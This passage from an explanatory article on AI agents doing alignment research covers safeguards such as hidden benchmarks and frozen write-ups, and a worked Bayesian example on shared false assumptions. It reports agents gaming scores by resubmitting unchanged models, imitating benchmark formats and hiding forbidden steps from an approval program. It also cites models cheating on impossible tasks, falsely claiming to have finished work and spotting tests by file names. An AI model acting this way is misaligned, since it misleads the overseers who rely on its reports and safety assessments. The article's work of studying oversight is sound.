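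In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the score on that kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on benchmarks the agents never saw.

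The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and the researchers checked the record of each for cheating. They found cheating in 39 (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to hide a forbidden step from the program that approved its code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

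The 2.4% covers only the cheating the researchers caught. The monitor used to confirm it, Claude Opus 4.8, is the same model that ran the agents, so it may have the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### What can replace trust in the author

When research is cheap to produce, much of the work shifts to checking it. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would take one person about 40 working weeks. The two studies relied instead on checks that work whether or not the agent is honest.

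A hidden test works like the protein contests, where groups submit predicted structures before the measurements are public. In the August study, the agents' instructions never mentioned the hidden benchmark, and the operating system kept them from reading it. But a hidden test loses some of its value whenever somebody uses it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used theirs to choose which leading methods to examine further, so they treated the Petri audits, which they had not used for that choice, as the final test.

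Testing on new datasets catches a different problem, a method that works only because of a peculiarity in the original data. The April study showed that the new data must differ enough from the original. Harder questions from the same collection did not expose the agents' shortcuts, but moving a method to another subject showed that it depended on the strong model's untrained guesses.

Frozen write-ups stop an agent from seeing that a method worked and then inventing a reason for it. Before training began, each agent in the August study had to write a short paper describing its method, why it might work, the training data and the settings. The system then locked the text and published it unchanged with the result. A second monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected it if the two differed or if the paper left out an important detail. Anyone can use these papers to repeat a result,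 and they also record failed ideas, which human scientists seldom publish.

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that the agents never see | Methods tuned to the visible tests, lucky scores | A flaw that the hidden and visible benchmarks share |
| New dataset or larger model | Methods that depend on one dataset or one model | Failures on systems that nobody has tried |
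| Write-up frozen before the result | Reasons invented afterwards, missing steps | A wrong explanation of a method that works |
| Program that reads the code and the agent's reasoning | Forbidden data, disguised steps | Tricks that the program doesn't recognise |

The frozen papers don't show that an agent's explanation is right. A Stockfish developer can also be wrong about why a change wins games. This matters little if people only want the method, but they need the right explanation to know whether it will still work on a much more capable system.

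Both studies also had a score to check against. The April study's score came from known labels, and the August study's came from benchmarks that people had already built. Some of those benchmarks grade answers by fixed rules, but others rely on an AI model's judgment. A problem that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks as proxies for how a model will behave in use, and didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

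### Mistakes without any intent to deceive

Bowkis and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems did most of a company's alignment research. The company would eventually need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that its next system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. A research system could sabotage this work by introducing errors, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every system involved was honest.

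Researchers in most fields make mistakes and correct them later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A company can't safely rely on later correction for its safety assessment of an AI system, because the first clear sign of a mistake might be serious harm from the system after its release.

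AI-written research may contain errors that people are especially bad at finding, because training on reviewers' approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss, and because AI may make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that builds a test for secret scheming and saves it in a file called `scheming_test.py`. The model being tested could read the file name and behave well. A reviewer who checked the experiment's design and statistics might not think to look at the name. If AI systems also start designing the metrics that other AI systems optimize, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that uses it.

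Even research with a clear result involves many small judgments. An agent searching for misbehaviour has to choose which situations to try, how to interpret an ambiguous reply and which findings to put in the summary. A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that people can't check these choices separately, because they occur throughout the project. The reader also thinks science corrects itself largely because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model did most of the research, they might make the same mistakes and then approve one another's work.

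Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment and don't estimate how often such errors would go unnoticed, but they cite companies' own tests in which current systems behaved badly on very hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of attempts. The companies could detect these cases, so the figures measure how often the systems gave misleading results but not how often people would miss them.

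### Ten favourable papers

An assessment can also be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company thinks, before reading any research, that its new system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Its AI researchers then write ten papers, each reporting a different test. An aligned system would pass every test, and a misaligned one would pass each test half the time. The system passes all ten.

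If the tests are independent, a misaligned system would pass them all with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the system is misaligned is then

(1/1,024) / (1 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption, such as that the system can't tell a test from ordinary use. If it can tell, a misaligned system will behave well in every test. The probability that a misaligned system passes all ten becomes

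0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that this system is misaligned is 0.101/1.101, or about 9%. The results are the same as before, but the risk is about 90 times as high.

| Papers, all favourable | Chance of misalignment if the papers are independent | With a 10% chance of a shared false assumption | With a 1% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.8% |
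| 5 | 3.0% | 11.4% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Ten more papers of the same kind would reduce the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. Research that reduced the chance of a false assumption from 10% to 1% would reduce the risk to 1.1%. A company in this position should therefore focus on testing the assumption, even though AI systems could easily supply another hundred papers.

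Researchers can sometimes check how much a model's ability to recognise tests affects its results. Leike reports that Anthropic found a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests, and removed it. His colleagues also looked inside the models to estimate how much this awareness affected the results. Their best guess was that it had some effect, but a small one compared with the improvement in the models' behaviour. Some doubt remains because the methods for looking inside a model make assumptions of their own, but the estimate provides some evidence on a question that would otherwise be left to assumption.

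Assumptions that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. No record of past cases shows how often ten favourable papers about a new AI system share a mistake, so the 10% in the example is a judgment. If one company put the chance at 1% and another at 10%, they would read the same papers and arrive at risk estimates that differ by a factor of eight. A company could ask an AI system to pick out the few papers that matter most, which would leave fewer connections to consider, but it would then have to trust the system's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as safety engineers do, but these can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

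### Where judgement is still needed

Today people can check whether a training method raises a score on tests its author never saw, whether the code matches the description, and whether a proof follows from its assumptions. Deciding what the score means takes judgement. For example, a small model supervising a larger one may or may not be a good guide to people supervising a system smarter than themselves. The score can't settle that, for the same reason that success on a training proxy doesn't show success on the true task.

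Leike writes that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and don't really know why. But he thinks they may not need to solve this problem first. Decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small part of his colleagues' time, so automating the engineering alone would let them do far more. They could also have AI systems try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and repeat those experiments several times.

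Repeating an experiment helps catch lucky results and careless errors, but not a mistaken assumption in its design, as the ten papers show. Saving engineering time is a better argument for using AI in alignment research, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the systems' judgement. The two Anthropic studies support this argument for problems with a score, though the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a high score on small models may not lead to a useful gain on large ones.

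Carlsmith's main hope is that the checkable research will make the rest easier to check. AI systems could run thousands of experiments on debate and other oversight methods, on how training carries over to new tasks, and on tools for reading a model's internal workings. People could then use the best resulting methods to evaluate conceptual work. He also expects companies in other fields to pay for better ways to judge AI-written research, since they face similar problems. But he cautions that researchers lack correct answers for the questions most like conceptual research, and that solutions from other fields may come too late.

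The sceptics' case is strongest on the last step, combining all the evidence into one estimate of risk. The August study doesn't test that step, because its agents were trying to raise scores from an automated audit, even when they worked on all ten problems at once. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would come closer. Researchers could give AI systems the notes and code from a finished project whose results came out after the systems' training data ended, and see whether the systems reach conclusions that later work supported. They could also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many another team finds with AI help.

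Suppose the second team found 30 of 40 planted errors. The company would then have some basis, which it currently lacks, for estimating how many mistakes remain in its own research. It should treat the 75% detection rate as optimistic, since planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The company would learn more by planting one false assumption that affects all the papers and seeing whether anyone notices.
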